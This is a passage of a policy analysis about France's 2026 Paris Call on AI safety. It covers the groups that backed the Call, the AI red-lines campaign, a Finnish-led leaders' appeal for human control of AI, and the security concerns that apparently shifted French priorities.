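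Four research and policy organisations backed the Call: LawZero, which is Bengio's AI safety organisation; Ifri, a French think tank on international relations; SaferAI; and AI Safety Connect. CeSIA, which has similar aims to the last two, is not on the list. SaferAI's staff had called the February 2025 summit a setback for managing AI risk, and AI Safety Connect had helped to write the September demands, most of which the Call weakened or ignored. They may have seen the Call as a first step that they could push governments to build on. Their difference with CeSIA may be more about tactics than substance, since a group can support a text that it finds weak.

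No trade union is on either list, nor is any group focused on present harms, and the text does not mention discrimination, jobs or the environment. Present harms did come up elsewhere at the Peace Forum, at a summit on childhood that Macron attended on 10 November. Participants there committed to testing and evaluating AI tools for children before use, according to the Élysée. But the Call returned to the narrow focus of Bletchley, which the groups that signed the October 2023 open letter had opposed.

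### Red lines, New Delhi and the leaders' appeal

For more than a year, French campaigners had tried to get governments to agree on something stronger. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie of CeSIA had announced during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, gave governments until the end of 2026. HOLO quotes Segerie as saying the aim was to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen" instead of reacting to a major incident.

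The India summit of February 2026 was the obvious place to advance this demand, but its declaration gave safe AI only one of seven sections. Segerie's workshop on red lines brought officials together without producing an agreement, and critics said the organisers had physically excluded civil society. In the zero-constraints newsletter, CeSIA proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and carries out inspections. CeSIA admitted that data centres differ from nuclear plants but thought some inspection methods would transfer. It expected companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It also welcomed a declaration in which 145 professors at German universities called for binding safety rules and an international agreement.

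Governments came closer to this position on 21 September 2026, when the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for AI to remain under human direction, supervision and control. The president of the European Commission and the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa, joined the appeal. They asked for safety tests before deployment, independent evaluations and more openness from companies, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. They also proposed studying an international oversight mechanism that would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

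France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea did not sign. Le Monde Informatique cautions that a missing signature does not mean opposition, and the French minister for AI had not commented. CeSIA and its partners welcomed the appeal three days later and urged more governments to join.

France and the other signatories of the Paris Call cite the September appeal as part of the groundwork for their text. Macron's text has companies' signatures, which the appeal lacked, and names specific dangers. But its wording on tests is weaker, and its signatories would only explore whether an information-sharing mechanism might help, while the September leaders wanted to study international oversight of AI. Japan and Britain, which did not join the appeal, are on the Dutch list of signatories to the Call. The looser wording may have made it easier for them to sign.

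### Why France changed course

In November 2025, two months after the red lines campaign launched, Macron was still concentrating on European industry. He told the Adopt AI Summit in Paris, "We have to stop being naïve," and asked public authorities and businesses to support European AI systems, Science|Business reported.

Campaigners had good access to people around the French government during the following year. In May 2026 CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum jointly consulted researchers on AI safety and cybersecurity. The consultation is the most direct link between CeSIA and the event where Macron presented the Call, but it was about public-interest research, and no part of the Call can be traced to it. SaferAI and AI Safety Connect were on the Canadian list as supporters of the finished text, but that doesn't show they helped write it. Catastrophic-risk groups have used the terms "loss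 of control" and "misalignment" for years, but AI companies and government testers use them too.

Other evidence also suggests that growing AI capabilities and security threats changed French priorities. The questionnaire for that consultation, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, 2026), reported that AI's proficiency in some offensive cyber skills had effectively doubled within a year and that, according to AI developers' own reports, attackers were already misusing general-purpose models. CeSIA also told its readers that former AI advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden had jointly warned that AI now posed immediate security risks. According to the United Nations transcript, a Peace Forum representative opened a July event with the French foreign ministry by recalling that AI in cyberspace had been "quite a bit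 a niche topic" in 2024 but had become a geopolitical matter in 2026.

France's most senior officials then took up the subject. The UN Security Council held an unprecedented session on AI on 23 September, and *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's reflections on it. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October, and that French companies were still waiting for a law on their cybersecurity duties almost two years after the EU's deadline. On 9 November, Macron explained this attention by saying that AI was advancing very quickly and that its real risks to collective security had already become visible.

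On the day of the meeting, France also accused Iran of a cyberattack that had defrosted refrigerators at about 700 supermarket sites in October. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* treats this as a separate story and does not link the attack to AI. The attack may have made cyber risks feel more urgent in Paris, but it can't be counted as an AI incident that caused the Call.

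The order of events favours the security explanation. If campaigning had been enough, France could have changed course after the red lines campaign launched, or signed the leaders' appeal when several of its neighbours did. Instead, it hosted its own initiative seven weeks after the appeal, following the defence council. Campaigners may still have played a smaller role. Officials who suddenly need a policy on dangerous AI tend to use ideas that are already available, and groups such as CeSIA and SaferAI had spent two years explaining theirs to French officials.

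France may also have wanted influence. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that the country is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence in AI safety instead, drawing on the expertise of its national AI institute. Hosting a meeting with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic suits that strategy better than signing a Finnish text.

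Macron still pursues the economic agenda of 2025. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that on 3 December, less than a month after the Call, he urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China. The French government now pursues both safety and acceleration, and the Call doesn't require it to choose between them.

### After the Call

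Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). An agreement there could include the United States and China, the two governments whose absence most weakens the Call, but getting them to agree would be much harder.

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley is in Geneva in June 2027. The Call doesn't mention it, and Switzerland is on neither list of signatories, so the Swiss hosts have no obligation to review what the signatories have done. Campaigners can still use the date as a checkpoint. By then the signatories will have had seven months to start the public repository of test results they agreed to create, and governments will have had as long to open their whistleblower channels. Outsiders can check both without access to a company's models. The Call contains no red lines, and the red lines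 campaign has an earlier deadline, the end of December 2026.
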